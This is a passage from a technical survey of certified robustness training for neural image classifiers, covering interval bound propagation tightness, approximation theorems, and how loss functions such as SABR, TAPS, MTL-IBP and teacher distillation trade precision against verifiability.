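Local tightness can overstate actual tightness because it leaves out unstable units. For example, the one-input network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|. At every nonzero x, only one unit is active, so nothing can cancel and local tightness is 1. But over the interval from −1 to 1, the true outputs range from 0 to 1 while IBP gives 0 to 2, so the actual τ is 0.5. Both units are unstable on this interval, and IBP adds their separate maximums of 1, although no input makes both units reach 1 at the same time.

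The linear theory therefore carries over only partly to ReLU networks. Once a unit is unstable, the two radius formulas no longer hold and the boxes need not share a centre. The sign condition still applies to the units active at a given input, provided the box is too small to switch any unit. A different input may activate other units, whose end-to-end matrix may have a different sign pattern. A ReLU network could thus satisfy the condition almost everywhere and still respond differently to the same pixel in different images, which a linear network cannot do. The limit of 2d − 1 free signs applies to each linear piece, not to the whole network.

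### Tightness before training

With random weights, about half the path products have each sign, and most of what IBP counts cancels out. Suppose every weight comes independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, and let n be the number of hidden units in a two-layer linear network. With the weights scaled to variance 1, the average size of a path product is 2/π, so IBP adds up n paths to about 0.64n. The true sum has random signs and grows only with the square root of n, to about 0.80√n. Mao and colleagues derive the exact ratio of the expected widths:

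$$\tau(n) = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{n+1}{2}\big)}{n\,\Gamma\big(\tfrac{n}{2}\big)} \approx \frac{1.25}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. For a width of 500, roughly that of the penultimate layer of CNN7, τ is 0.056, so about 94% of the width of the IBP box is slack.

Tightness falls much faster with depth than with width. Grouping the layers in pairs shows that the expected tightness of an L-layer linear network is at most τ(n)^⌊L/2⌋, where n is now the width of the narrowest hidden layer. For seven layers with at least 500 units in each hidden layer, this bound is at most 0.056³, which is less than 0.0002.

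The variance of the weights cancels out of these formulas, so the initialization that Shi and colleagues proposed stops the IBP box from growing but does not change the proportion of slack in it. Mao and colleagues confirmed this in untrained networks with that initialization. As they made the networks deeper or wider, the IBP loss changed little while tightness fell by orders of magnitude. A well-scaled IBP loss at the start of training therefore does not show that the bounds are accurate.

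ReLUs raise the initial tightness slightly. If the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, each hidden unit of a two-layer network is off with probability one half. Half the paths then disappear, so the expected IBP width falls by half, but the true width falls only by a factor of √2. Local tightness is therefore √2 times that of the linear network, or about 0.08 at width 500. In simulations on MNIST, the factor was 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, compared with 1.414 in theory. The convolutional result is close even though these networks reuse the same weights at many positions and so don't fully satisfy the assumptions.

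### Why IBP training should raise tightness

Two paths that cancel each other contribute nothing to the network's output but enlarge the IBP radius. If training removes both, the predictions stay the same and the IBP loss falls. Mao and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem about the gradient. Let R(ε) be the average IBP loss of a deep linear network, so that R(0) is its ordinary loss. Under certain assumptions,

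$$\big\langle \nabla_\theta\big(R(\epsilon) - R(0)\big),\; \nabla_\theta\, \tau \big\rangle \le 0$$

A small gradient step that reduces the part of the loss added by the box then cannot lower τ, to first order.

The assumptions are restrictive. One is that tightness is homogeneous, meaning that every entry of |W<sub>L</sub>⋯W<sub>1</sub>| is the same multiple of the corresponding entry of |W<sub>L</sub>|⋯|W<sub>1</sub>|. Even the 2 × 2 example violates this, because the ratio is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

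Another assumption limits how strongly the true radius may respond to the weights. One version of the theorem requires the relative gradient of each true entry (the length of its gradient divided by the entry) to be at most half that of the IBP entry. A two-layer linear network cannot meet this condition. Changing one weight alters the signed sum over paths and the sum of absolute values by the same amount, up to sign, so the two gradients have the same length. Since the true entry is at most as large as the IBP entry, its relative gradient is at least as large. In deeper networks the gradient lengths can differ, so this argument does not rule the condition out. The proof of this version also treats the slope of the loss as fixed while the weights change.

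Even where the theorem applies, it covers only the part of the loss that the box adds. The gradient of the ordinary loss could point the other way, towards weights that cancel. The intuition about redundant paths is sound, but experiments provide better evidence that IBP training raises tightness. Mao and colleagues found high values of τ in IBP-trained ReLU networks and low values in PGD-trained ones.

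### Why width helps

Images have many pixels, but their content varies in far fewer independent ways, so an ordinary network can pass them through a narrow layer while losing little information. Mao and colleagues show that such a layer preserves boxes less well.

They consider data with d coordinates that lie in a subspace of only k dimensions, with k much smaller than d and the subspace oriented at random. A linear layer projects each point to k numbers, and a second one maps these back to d coordinates. Every data point comes back unchanged. A box around it comes back larger, by an average factor of

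$$\frac{2}{\pi}\,k \;\text{ for the layer-wise box} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\frac{\Gamma\big(\tfrac{k+1}{2}\big)}{\Gamma\big(\tfrac{k}{2}\big)} \approx 0.80\sqrt{k} \;\text{ for the optimal box}$$

when d is large. With k = 100, the true radius is about 8 times ε and the IBP radius about 64 times. The eightfold growth is real, because each reconstructed coordinate mixes many input coordinates and perturbations of all of them can add up. The further factor of eight is slack.

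With a hidden layer of width d, both matrices can be the identity, so every coordinate has its own path and the box keeps its original size. A width of k is enough for points, but boxes need the full width d to pass through without growing. Greater width lowers tightness in a random network, but it also makes it easier for training to keep paths separate. The second effect may explain why Mao and colleagues measured higher certified accuracy for wider networks trained with IBP.

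However, the model is only a rough guide to classification, because a classifier can discard most of its input rather than reconstruct it, and a trained network does not project onto a random subspace.

### What exact or nearly exact networks can compute

If exact bounds always required linear networks with restricted signs, IBP would have a hard ceiling on accuracy. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove that ReLU networks have no such ceiling, provided that nearly exact bounds are good enough. Let f be a continuous function on a bounded and closed set of inputs. For every tolerance δ > 0 there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box in that set, the interval n<sup>♯</sup> that IBP computes satisfies

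$$[\,l+\delta,\; u-\delta\,] \;\subseteq\; n^\sharp(\text{box}) \;\subseteq\; [\,l-\delta,\; u+\delta\,]$$

where l and u are the true minimum and maximum of f on the box. A box may be a single point, so the network also approximates f itself to within δ.

Baader and colleagues conclude that, because an accurate trained network is itself a continuous function, there exists another network that is as accurate and that IBP can certify as well as a complete verifier certifies the original. This excludes cases that the original network decides by a margin smaller than δ. In their view, if training does not find the second network, either the architecture is too small or the optimizer has failed.

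As in the linear case, the same function can have precise bounds in one network and loose ones in another. Baader and colleagues use a ramp that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. They give two networks that compute it perfectly, and on the interval from 0 to 1 IBP returns [0, 1.5] for one and the correct [0, 1] for the other. A simple pair with this behaviour is

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\big)$$

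For x between 0 and 2, IBP bounds the expression on the left by [−1, 2], because the second ReLU has to cancel the first beyond x = 1. The nested expression cuts off negative values instead, so IBP returns exactly [0, 1].

The general proof also relies mainly on clipping. Baader and colleagues divide the range of f into thin horizontal slices of height δ/2 and approximate each slice with a small network. Each network adds up "bumps", functions that equal 1 on one block of a fine grid over the input space and fall to 0 before they reach the neighbouring grid points. The network then clips the sum at 1, so the bounds on a slice are off by at most its height. Only two slices near the true minimum of f on the box and two near the true maximum can have inexact bounds, so the total error at each end is at most δ.

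Such a network would be too large to build for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and even splitting each value's range in half gives a grid of 2<sup>3072</sup> cells, a number with 925 digits. Smaller networks may well exist, but Baader and colleagues leave the required size to future work and offer no training method.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) later proved a similar theorem for many other activation functions, and *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) addressed the question for the rounded arithmetic that computers use.

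### Where interval analysis must fail

The tolerance δ is essential. Without it, IBP would have to certify every box strictly inside the region that belongs to each point, however close the box comes to the boundary between classes. A network for which IBP can do this is called completely provable. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows that no feed-forward ReLU network is completely provable for a dataset of three points on a line, with regions such as [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3], although a network with one hidden layer can classify all the regions correctly.

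Two touching regions pose no problem, because the function f(x) = x separates negative from positive inputs and IBP bounds it exactly. With three regions and alternating labels, the output has to rise and then fall, passing through zero at each border. Boxes close to a border therefore leave almost no margin for error, and for any given network, some box has a margin smaller than the slack in the IBP bounds.

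The two theorems are compatible because they differ in whether the network or the box is chosen first. For a fixed tolerance, some network is precise enough on all boxes, but for a fixed network, there is a box on which it is not precise enough. If the regions to certify are some distance apart, there is a function with a fixed margin on all of them, and the approximation theorem gives a network that IBP can certify.

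Mirman and colleagues present their impossibility result as an explanation of the gap between certified and standard accuracy. The general theorem does not seem strong enough to support that explanation, because certified accuracy only counts boxes of one fixed radius around test images and does not require proofs for every box up to the decision boundary.

Their result for networks with a single hidden layer does apply to separated regions. It uses points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels. The network must output exactly +1 or −1 at each point, and IBP must prove the correct sign within a radius α of it. No network with one hidden layer can meet both requirements for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. At α = 0.5, this rules out nine or more points, even though neighboring regions are a full unit apart.

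The cause is again cancellation. The network needs more ReLUs each time the output changes direction, and a ReLU that becomes active as x increases stays active for all larger x. The true slope remains moderate because positive and negative contributions cancel, but IBP uses the sum of their absolute values, which keeps growing towards the ends of the row of points. A deeper network can avoid this by cutting contributions off, as in the ramp example, so depth is useful for precise bounds even though it lowers tightness in a random network.

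For some simple functions, a ReLU network's interval bounds can come within δ of exact but cannot be exact. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) recall that no ReLU network can encode certain convex, piecewise linear functions of one variable with exact IBP bounds. More precise relaxations allow exact bounds for more of these functions. They can also exponentially enlarge the set of networks that encode a given function with exact bounds, which might make such a network easier to find. But with several inputs, even the most precise relaxation that treats each neuron separately cannot give exact bounds for every convex, monotone, piecewise linear function.

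### Existence and training

The approximation theorem shows that IBP does not force an accuracy loss on ReLU networks of unlimited size. But training uses a fixed architecture, whose hidden layers may be too narrow to separate paths as required. Finding the right weights is also hard in general. According to Mirman and colleagues, *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* shows that translating an arbitrary network into a form that IBP can analyse is NP-hard.

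Mao and colleagues cite a proof that IBP training of a sufficiently wide network converges to a global optimum with high probability. For networks of that width, this would resolve the concern about the optimizer but not the one about accuracy, because a network that minimizes the IBP loss on the training images may not have the best standard or certified accuracy on new images.

The 2 × 2 example shows that the gradient may not point to a better solution even when one is close at hand. Let both layers use the matrix

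$$\sqrt{2}\begin{pmatrix} \cos\varphi & \sin\varphi \\ \sin\varphi & -\cos\varphi \end{pmatrix}$$

At φ = 45° this is the matrix from the example. The outputs are 2x₁ and 2x₂ for every φ, so φ does not affect the function, but the IBP radius is 2(1 + |sin 2φ|)ε. At φ = 0 this equals the true radius of 2ε. At 45° it reaches its maximum of 4ε. Its slope with respect to φ is zero there, so the gradient has no component in the direction that would make the bound exact.

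A small random disturbance would break this tie, and further steps could then remove all the slack without changing the predictions. This is possible because the hidden layer is as wide as the input and this function has an exact form of the same size. No theorem guarantees either condition for an image classifier with a fixed architecture, and where they don't hold, training can lower the IBP loss only by changing the function the network computes.

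## What unsound training losses compute

A training method can reduce the penalty for slack by allowing the loss to fall below the worst-case loss. The methods that do this combine attacks with interval bounds. They differ in what they use each one for, and therefore in which step makes the loss unsound.

### A small box around an attack point

SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, keeps IBP but gives it a smaller box to propagate. For each training image, it goes through these steps:

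1. PGD searches the allowed box for a point x<sub>adv</sub> with a high loss.
2. Clipping x<sub>adv</sub> to the box of radius (1 − λ)ε around the image gives a new centre x′.
3. IBP propagates the box of radius λε around x′, and the cross-entropy of the resulting upper bounds is the SABR loss.

The clipping moves no coordinate by more than λε, so the small box still contains x<sub>adv</sub> and lies inside the allowed one. At λ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the small box takes up one part in 10<sup>3072</sup> of the allowed box's volume.

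The bound covers only inputs inside the small box that SABR chooses, so the loss is generally not sound, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge. But the possible underestimate is limited. The box contains x<sub>adv</sub>, so the SABR loss is at least as high as the loss at that point. For every λ, it can therefore underestimate the worst-case loss only if PGD fails to find the worst input, and by no more than the loss at x<sub>adv</sub> does.

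*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) reports that SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 also multiplies intermediate bounds by 0.8 before each ReLU. The shrunken intervals may not contain every value that occurs, even for inputs in the small box.

### An attack inside the network

TAPS, which Mao and colleagues introduced, keeps the whole allowed box but stops propagating it partway. IBP runs through the early layers and produces a box of possible values at the cut. PGD then searches that box for values that raise the outputs of the remaining layers, with a separate search for each logit difference. The loss is

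$$L_{\mathrm{TAPS}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq t} e^{\hat u_i}\Big)$$

where û<sub>i</sub> is the highest value of z<sub>i</sub> − z<sub>t</sub> that the search has found.

The box at the cut is sound because it contains everything the early layers can produce, but it also contains combinations that no input produces. The loss would be sound too if PGD always found the maximum over this box, but PGD may miss it. Suppose a logit difference has a maximum of −0.5 over the allowed inputs, the impossible combinations raise the maximum over the box to −0.2, and PGD finds only −0.45. The box's overestimate of 0.3 and PGD's shortfall of 0.25 nearly cancel. Mao and colleagues designed TAPS around this cancellation, but the two errors need not be similar in size. The loss cannot exceed the IBP loss, because every value PGD finds lies within the IBP bounds. Unlike the SABR loss, it has no fixed floor,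 since the search at the cut could miss an error that an ordinary attack on the input would find.

Training the early layers requires a further approximation, because the point that PGD returns has no useful derivative with respect to the limits of the box. Mao and colleagues therefore assign one. In each coordinate, the derivative with respect to a limit is 1 if the point lies on that limit and falls linearly to 0 at the middle of the interval. With this derivative, the early layers learn to produce smaller boxes, while the later layers become robust to the combinations that remain.

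COLT, a method from 2020, also attacks a region inside the network and loses the guarantee at the same step. As Mao and colleagues describe it, COLT bounds the layers before a chosen cut with zonotopes, a more precise relaxation than boxes, but does not pass gradients back across the cut, so it trains only the layers after it. Training starts with the cut at the input and moves it through the network in stages. The early layers are never trained to keep their bounds precise, so certification needs a slow exact solver, and training a four-layer network takes almost two days.

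### Mixing the two losses

MTL-IBP leaves both the attack and the bound intact and averages their losses:

$$L_{\mathrm{MTL}} = (1-\alpha)\,L(f_\theta(x_{\mathrm{adv}}), t) + \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}(x, t, \epsilon)$$

Averaging breaks the guarantee. The same happens in the mixture that Gowal and colleagues used, which has the unaltered image in place of the attack point and κ = 1 − α.

In the two-class example, the worst allowed perturbation gives a logit difference of −0.5 and a loss of 0.474, while the IBP loss is 1.313. Suppose an attack raises the logit difference only to −0.6, for a loss of 0.437. The MTL-IBP loss is then 0.437 + 0.876α, which exceeds the true worst-case loss only if α is above about 0.042. De Palma and colleagues, who introduced the method, chose values of α above and below this threshold. ImageNet64 in the table is the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset with images reduced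 to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Benchmark | α for MTL-IBP | Loss in the example | Above 0.474? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.004 | 0.441 | No |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.446 | No |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01 | 0.446 | No |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 0.05 | 0.481 | Yes |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.508 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.875 | Yes |

The threshold depends on the network. With an IBP bound of +100 instead of +1, the IBP loss would be about 100, and even α = 0.004 would give a total of 0.84, well above the worst-case loss. The same α can therefore overestimate the worst-case loss while the bounds are loose and underestimate it once training has tightened them. Such a small weight can still affect training because it strongly penalises very loose bounds, although it has little effect once they are tight.

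Halving the last layer lowers the pure IBP loss, and a small α also removes this incentive. Halving raises the attack loss from 0.437 to 0.554, so it lowers the MTL-IBP loss only if α is above about 0.26. Of the α values in the table, only the one for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is that large.

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the adversarial term can also exceed the worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues compute the IBP loss for the intended radius of 2/255 but let the attack move each pixel by up to 4.2/255, so the attack can find a loss that no allowed input reaches. If it raised the logit difference in the example to −0.2, its loss would be 0.598, and the total would exceed the worst-case loss at every α.

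De Palma and colleagues also propose CC-IBP, which mixes the logit differences before applying the cross-entropy. Each wrong class contributes (1 − α) times its logit difference at the attack point plus α times its IBP bound u<sub>i</sub>. In the example this gives −0.6 + 1.6α, which reaches the true value of −0.5 at α = 0.0625. Because cross-entropy is convex, the CC-IBP loss never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss for the same α. Their third variant, Exp-IBP, averages the logarithms of the two losses, and its threshold in the example is about 0.073.

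IBP-R adds a penalty on loose bounds to adversarial training, again with an enlarged attack radius. The penalty is based on the area of the relaxations that a verifier would use. For an unstable ReLU with input limits l < 0 < u, the smallest convex relaxation is a triangle with area |l|u/2, which shrinks to zero as the unit becomes stable. Because the penalty measures how difficult the network is to verify rather than how high its loss can rise, no setting makes the total a bound on the worst-case loss.

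### How precise the estimates are

Mao and colleagues measured how far several of these estimates are from the exact worst case. They computed the exact values with mixed-integer programming for every MNIST test image, on a small convolutional network trained with TAPS. They replaced the cross-entropy with the largest logit difference between a wrong class and the correct one, which a mixed-integer solver can maximise exactly. On the same images, they computed the estimates of IBP, PGD with 50 steps and 3 restarts, SABR with λ = 0.4, and TAPS.

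IBP always overestimated the worst-case loss. SABR's mean error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was about a thirtieth. TAPS also had the smallest mean absolute error and the smallest variance, so its small mean error was not the result of large errors cancelling across images. It was also more precise than PGD. Mao and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained with other methods.

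From this they infer that precision explains the gains in accuracy. They argue that IBP systematically understates the network's robustness, so training uses capacity to correct a weakness that does not exist. A more precise estimate would free that capacity for classification. The results for the small networks fit this explanation. The SABR-trained network had higher standard and certified accuracy than the IBP-trained one, and TAPS, the most precise method, gave the highest certified accuracy.

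TAPS trains on the product of the loss from its precise estimate (the TAPS loss) and the IBP loss. A weight w sets how much the gradient of the TAPS loss counts relative to that of the IBP loss. Mao and colleagues varied w on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. They evaluated the networks in the last three rows on only part of the test set, because certification took too long.

| Training loss | Standard accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Certified accuracy |
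|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 97.6% | 93.37% | 93.15% |
| Product, w = 5 | 97.94% | 94.01% | 93.62% |
| Product, w = 10 | 98.25% | 94.43% | 93.02% |
| Product, w = 20 | 98.75% | 94.33% | 82.67% |
| Product, TAPS gradient only | 98.0% | 94.00% | 45.00% |
| TAPS alone | 98.5% | 94.50% | 17.50% |

A network trained on the TAPS loss alone withstands attacks about as well as the others, but the verifier can prove robustness for only 17.5% of the images. The most precise loss in the comparison must therefore be combined with an imprecise one to produce networks that are easy to certify.

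The worst-case loss depends only on the function a network computes, while the difficulty of proving robustness also depends on how the weights implement that function. An exact worst-case loss would be identical for the two ramp networks of Baader and colleagues, so training on it would not favor the one that IBP bounds exactly. Some of the error that Mao and colleagues set out to remove therefore also pushes training toward verifiable networks.

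Mao and colleagues' results for the larger CNN7 do not follow the order of precision either. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, TAPS reaches 75.09% standard and 61.56% certified accuracy, both lower than the 79.24% and 62.84% they list for SABR. They point out that the two methods relax different parts of the network. TAPS reduces the penalty only in the later layers, whereas SABR shrinks the box from the start, so it must balance too little regularization in the early layers against too much in the later ones. Their combined method, STAPS, propagates a small SABR box up to the cut and attacks the resulting region. It reaches 79.76% and 62.98%, slightly above SABR on both. The slack's location in the network may matter as much as the size of the final error.

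Stronger attacks during training bring little benefit. With TAPS on MNIST at perturbation radius 0.3, increasing the number of PGD steps from 1 to 100 raised certified accuracy only from 93.36% to 93.46% and lowered standard accuracy from 98.22% to 97.94%. A weak attack is evidently good enough for training, even though it underestimates the worst-case loss by more than a strong one does.

### The case for adjustability

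De Palma and colleagues instead hypothesize that the ability to choose a point between the adversarial loss and the IBP loss matters more than the formula that connects them or the distance from the true worst-case loss. They call a family of losses expressive if a single parameter moves it continuously from the adversarial loss at 0 to the IBP loss at 1, and the loss never decreases as the parameter grows. MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP meet this definition by construction. SABR also meets it, with λ as the parameter.

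To test the role of precision, they trained CNN7 with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images and used the rest for validation. They tried five parameter values for each method, from 0.001 to 0.03 at 2/255 and from 0.3 to 0.7 at 8/255. Computing the exact worst-case loss is infeasible for a network of this size, so they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on every logit difference for 100 validation images and used the resulting bound instead.

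For each loss, they then identified the setting with the lowest sum of standard loss and branch-and-bound loss, and the setting whose training loss was closest on average to the branch-and-bound loss. They retrained with each setting on all the training images. The table gives the resulting standard and certified accuracies on the test set, in per cent, with the parameter value in brackets.

| Radius | Loss | Lowest validation loss | Closest estimate |
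|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.95 / 63.70 (0.01) | 81.93 / 61.12 (0.003) |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.26 / 63.33 (0.007) | 79.86 / 62.43 (0.003) |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.69 / 63.33 (0.01) | 81.48 / 60.01 (0.003) |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 53.62 / 35.11 (0.5) | 51.45 / 35.29 (0.7) |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 57.15 / 33.84 (0.3) | 57.15 / 33.84 (0.3) |
| 8/255 | SABR | 57.23 / 33.47 (0.4) | 51.95 / 35.01 (0.7) |

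The two criteria agree in only one of the six cases. At 2/255, the settings with the lowest validation loss overestimate the branch-and-bound loss, and at 8/255 they underestimate it. The enlarged attack radius probably accounts for part of the overestimate at 2/255, where the IBP share is tiny.

The result at 2/255 is more reliable than the one at 8/255. The branch-and-bound loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so a training loss above it must also be above the true worst-case loss. At 8/255, the bound may still have been loose after 15 seconds, so a training loss below it could be close to the true worst-case loss or above it.

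The results in the table support the conclusion that the closest estimate is not reliably the best one to train on, but they do not show that precision is harmful. In the five cases where the settings differ, one has higher standard accuracy and the other has higher certified accuracy. De Palma and colleagues rank the networks by the sum of the two accuracies, which is reasonable but arbitrary. By that measure, the closest estimate scores lower than the other setting by 0.3 to 1.5 points at 2/255, and by 2.0 points for CC-IBP and 3.7 points for SABR at 8/255.

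The SABR runs at 2/255 also challenge the original explanation of that method. Müller and colleagues motivated SABR with the idea that a small box around an attack point captures the worst case of the whole allowed region. De Palma and colleagues used the enlarged radius of 4.2/255 for SABR too, so with λ = 0.01 the small box could lie entirely outside that region. The network still reached higher standard and certified accuracy than the 79.24% and 62.84% originally published for SABR. If boxes outside the allowed region work as well, the method does not need to select a part of the region that contains the worst input.

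### Weighing the two accounts

SABR improves greatly on IBP at small radii, plausibly because it is more precise. But its smaller box reduces both the error and the penalty on the weights, so the comparison cannot show which reduction is responsible. When these effects are separated, as when TAPS trains without its IBP term, the more precise loss gives much lower certified accuracy.

The best evidence for adjustability is that different formulas perform similarly once tuned. On TinyImageNet, De Palma and colleagues report 38.61% standard and 26.39% certified accuracy for CC-IBP, 37.56% and 26.09% for MTL-IBP, and 38.68% and 25.85% for SABR after their own tuning. Müller and colleagues had reported 28.85% and 20.46% for SABR with λ = 0.4. De Palma and colleagues lowered λ to 0.01 but also made the ℓ1 penalty on the weights fifty times as strong, so the improvement does not measure the effect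 of λ alone.

Similar results from several expressive losses do not yet show that a loss must be expressive, since one that isn't might do just as well after the same tuning. IBP-R offers a partial test. Its penalty can be turned down to zero, which leaves adversarial training, but turning it up does not lead to the IBP loss. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained it alongside the others, with four runs of each:

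| Loss | CIFAR-10, 2/255: standard / certified | TinyImageNet, 1/255: standard / certified |
|---|---|---|
| SABR | 79.38% / 63.54% | 41.13% / 26.46% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 63.21% | 41.20% / 26.37% |
| IBP-R | 79.55% / 60.84% | 41.10% / 25.95% |

IBP-R loses between two and three points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at nearly the same standard accuracy. On TinyImageNet the difference is about half a point, which is within measurement uncertainty. The gap is much larger on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the results De Palma and colleagues collected from the literature put certified accuracy at 27.55% for IBP-R and 27.50% for COLT, against 35.44% for MTL-IBP. This fits the adjustability account, because the best values of α are large at 8/255 and a method that cannot approach the IBP loss has no equivalent setting. But IBP-R and COLT also differ from MTL-IBP in other ways, so the comparison is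 only suggestive.

The attack end of the range also matters. When De Palma and colleagues used the unaltered image in place of the attack point in MTL-IBP, certified accuracy at 2/255 fell from 63.24% to 36.09%, although they had raised α to compensate. At 8/255 it fell only from 35.44% to 33.62%. With a small α, the IBP term is too weak to make the network robust by itself, so most of the robustness has to come from the adversarial term.

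Adjustability is a property of a family of losses, so it doesn't predict which α will work, and practitioners have to search for the value on each benchmark. The rest of the training procedure can also matter more than the formula. De Palma and colleagues note that Fan and Li had already trained with the equal mixture, α = 0.5, in a staged procedure like that of COLT. IBP certified 26.22% of the CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255 for that network, compared with about 34.6% for MTL-IBP with the same α. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to the staged procedure and to their own use of the initialization and regularization of Shi and colleagues.

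Near the best settings, adjustability explains the evidence better than the other account does. Nothing in the experiments suggests that the training loss should aim for the exact worst-case loss or must stay above it. The useful amount of IBP appears to be whatever makes the network verifiable while reducing accuracy the least, and this amount varies with the radius.

### Learning from a robust teacher

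Two papers from 2026 change the loss in another way, using distillation, in which a student network is trained to imitate a teacher network. The teacher has the same architecture as the student and has already been adversarially trained. It is accurate and withstands attacks well but is hard to certify.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a term to the CC-IBP loss that draws the student's features towards the teacher's. The features are the activations just before the last linear layer. For feature j, let g<sub>j</sub> be the teacher's value on the unaltered image, s<sub>j</sub> the student's value at the attack point, and [l<sub>j</sub>, h<sub>j</sub>] the student's IBP interval. The added term is

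$$\beta \sum_j \max\big\{(a_j - g_j)^2,\; (b_j - g_j)^2\big\}, \qquad a_j = (1-\alpha)s_j + \alpha l_j, \quad b_j = (1-\alpha)s_j + \alpha h_j$$

At α = 0, the sum is the squared distance between the teacher's features and the student's at the attack point. At α = 1, it is an upper bound on that distance over all allowed inputs. De Palma uses the same α as in the CC-IBP loss and sets β to 5 divided by the number of features.

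The term is never negative, so it can raise the total above the worst-case loss. The loss is still not sound in any useful sense, because the term measures disagreement with the teacher's features, and a student can disagree with those while classifying every allowed input correctly.

The next table compares CC-Dist with CC-IBP, averaged over six training runs.

| Benchmark | CC-IBP: standard / certified | CC-Dist: standard / certified |
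|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% / 63.51% | 81.59% / 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% / 34.89% | 55.18% / 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% / 26.45% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41% / 13.56% | 28.62% / 14.12% |

All the differences except the one in certified accuracy at 8/255 are significant by De Palma's criterion, which is that the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The teachers are nearly impossible to certify on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, the verifier proved robustness on 1.2% of the first 500 test images for the teacher and 64.4% for the student. Teachers without adversarial training gave worse results, so the benefit depends on more than the teacher's accuracy.

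Distillation also raised the standard accuracy of SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R by 1.4 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and by 2.7 to 3.1 points on TinyImageNet. The gain in certified accuracy fell outside the confidence intervals only for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, neither SABR nor MTL-IBP improved significantly, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at radii this large.

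Melis and colleagues keep the teacher away from the bounds. Their method, AD-CERT, starts from the MTL-IBP loss and replaces the adversarial term:

$$L_{\mathrm{AD\text{-}CERT}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\mathrm{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{student}}(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}(x, t, \epsilon)$$

P is the vector of probabilities that a network assigns to the classes, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The student should assign the same probabilities to the attacked image as the teacher assigns to the unaltered one. Melis and colleagues point out that this term, unlike the adversarial loss, is not a formal lower bound on the worst-case loss.

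In the two-class example, the student gives the wrong class a probability of 0.354 at the attack point. With the ordinary label, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit difference is 0.354, so training lowers the difference, and the slope never quite reaches zero. If the teacher gives the wrong class a probability of 0.2, the slope is 0.354 − 0.2 = 0.154, and it reaches zero once the student matches the teacher. Training on the teacher's probabilities therefore doesn't push the student to become more confident than the teacher.

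The same numbers show a weakness in judging a loss by whether it exceeds the worst-case loss. The KL term is 0.057, below the worst-case loss of 0.474. Melis and colleagues prove that it differs from the cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities as labels only by a constant that does not depend on the student. Here that constant is 0.500, so the cross-entropy is 0.557, above the worst-case loss. The two losses are on opposite sides of the worst-case loss, but they have the same gradients and would train the same network. A sound loss can improve the weights only through its gradients, and being above the worst-case loss does not by itself determine those gradients.

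Melis and colleagues report state-of-the-art certified accuracy among ReLU networks on several benchmarks. In the same set-up, distilling the teacher's outputs gave up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy than distilling its features, as CC-Dist does, though the typical difference was smaller. Both papers improve on earlier results by changing what the student learns from attacks, while keeping an IBP term so that the network stays verifiable.

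## Measured tightness and accuracy across training methods

All the leading methods, including those that learn from a teacher, keep some IBP in the loss. If IBP makes networks verifiable by making their interval bounds more exact, it should raise the propagation tightness τ, the true output width divided by the IBP width. Mao and colleagues measured τ in networks they trained on CIFAR-10 with several methods. They used the local approximation, so the values for PGD-trained networks, which have many unstable units, are less certain than the others.

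### Tightness and the perturbation radius

In the broadest experiment, Mao and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network with IBP, SABR and PGD at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05, or from about 1/400 of a step to nearly 13 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. They evaluated each network at its own training radius.

With both IBP and SABR, τ rises with the radius until it reaches 0.98, but with PGD it hardly changes. PGD training also makes a network more robust as the radius grows, so interval bounds become exact because they are used in the loss, not because of robustness alone.

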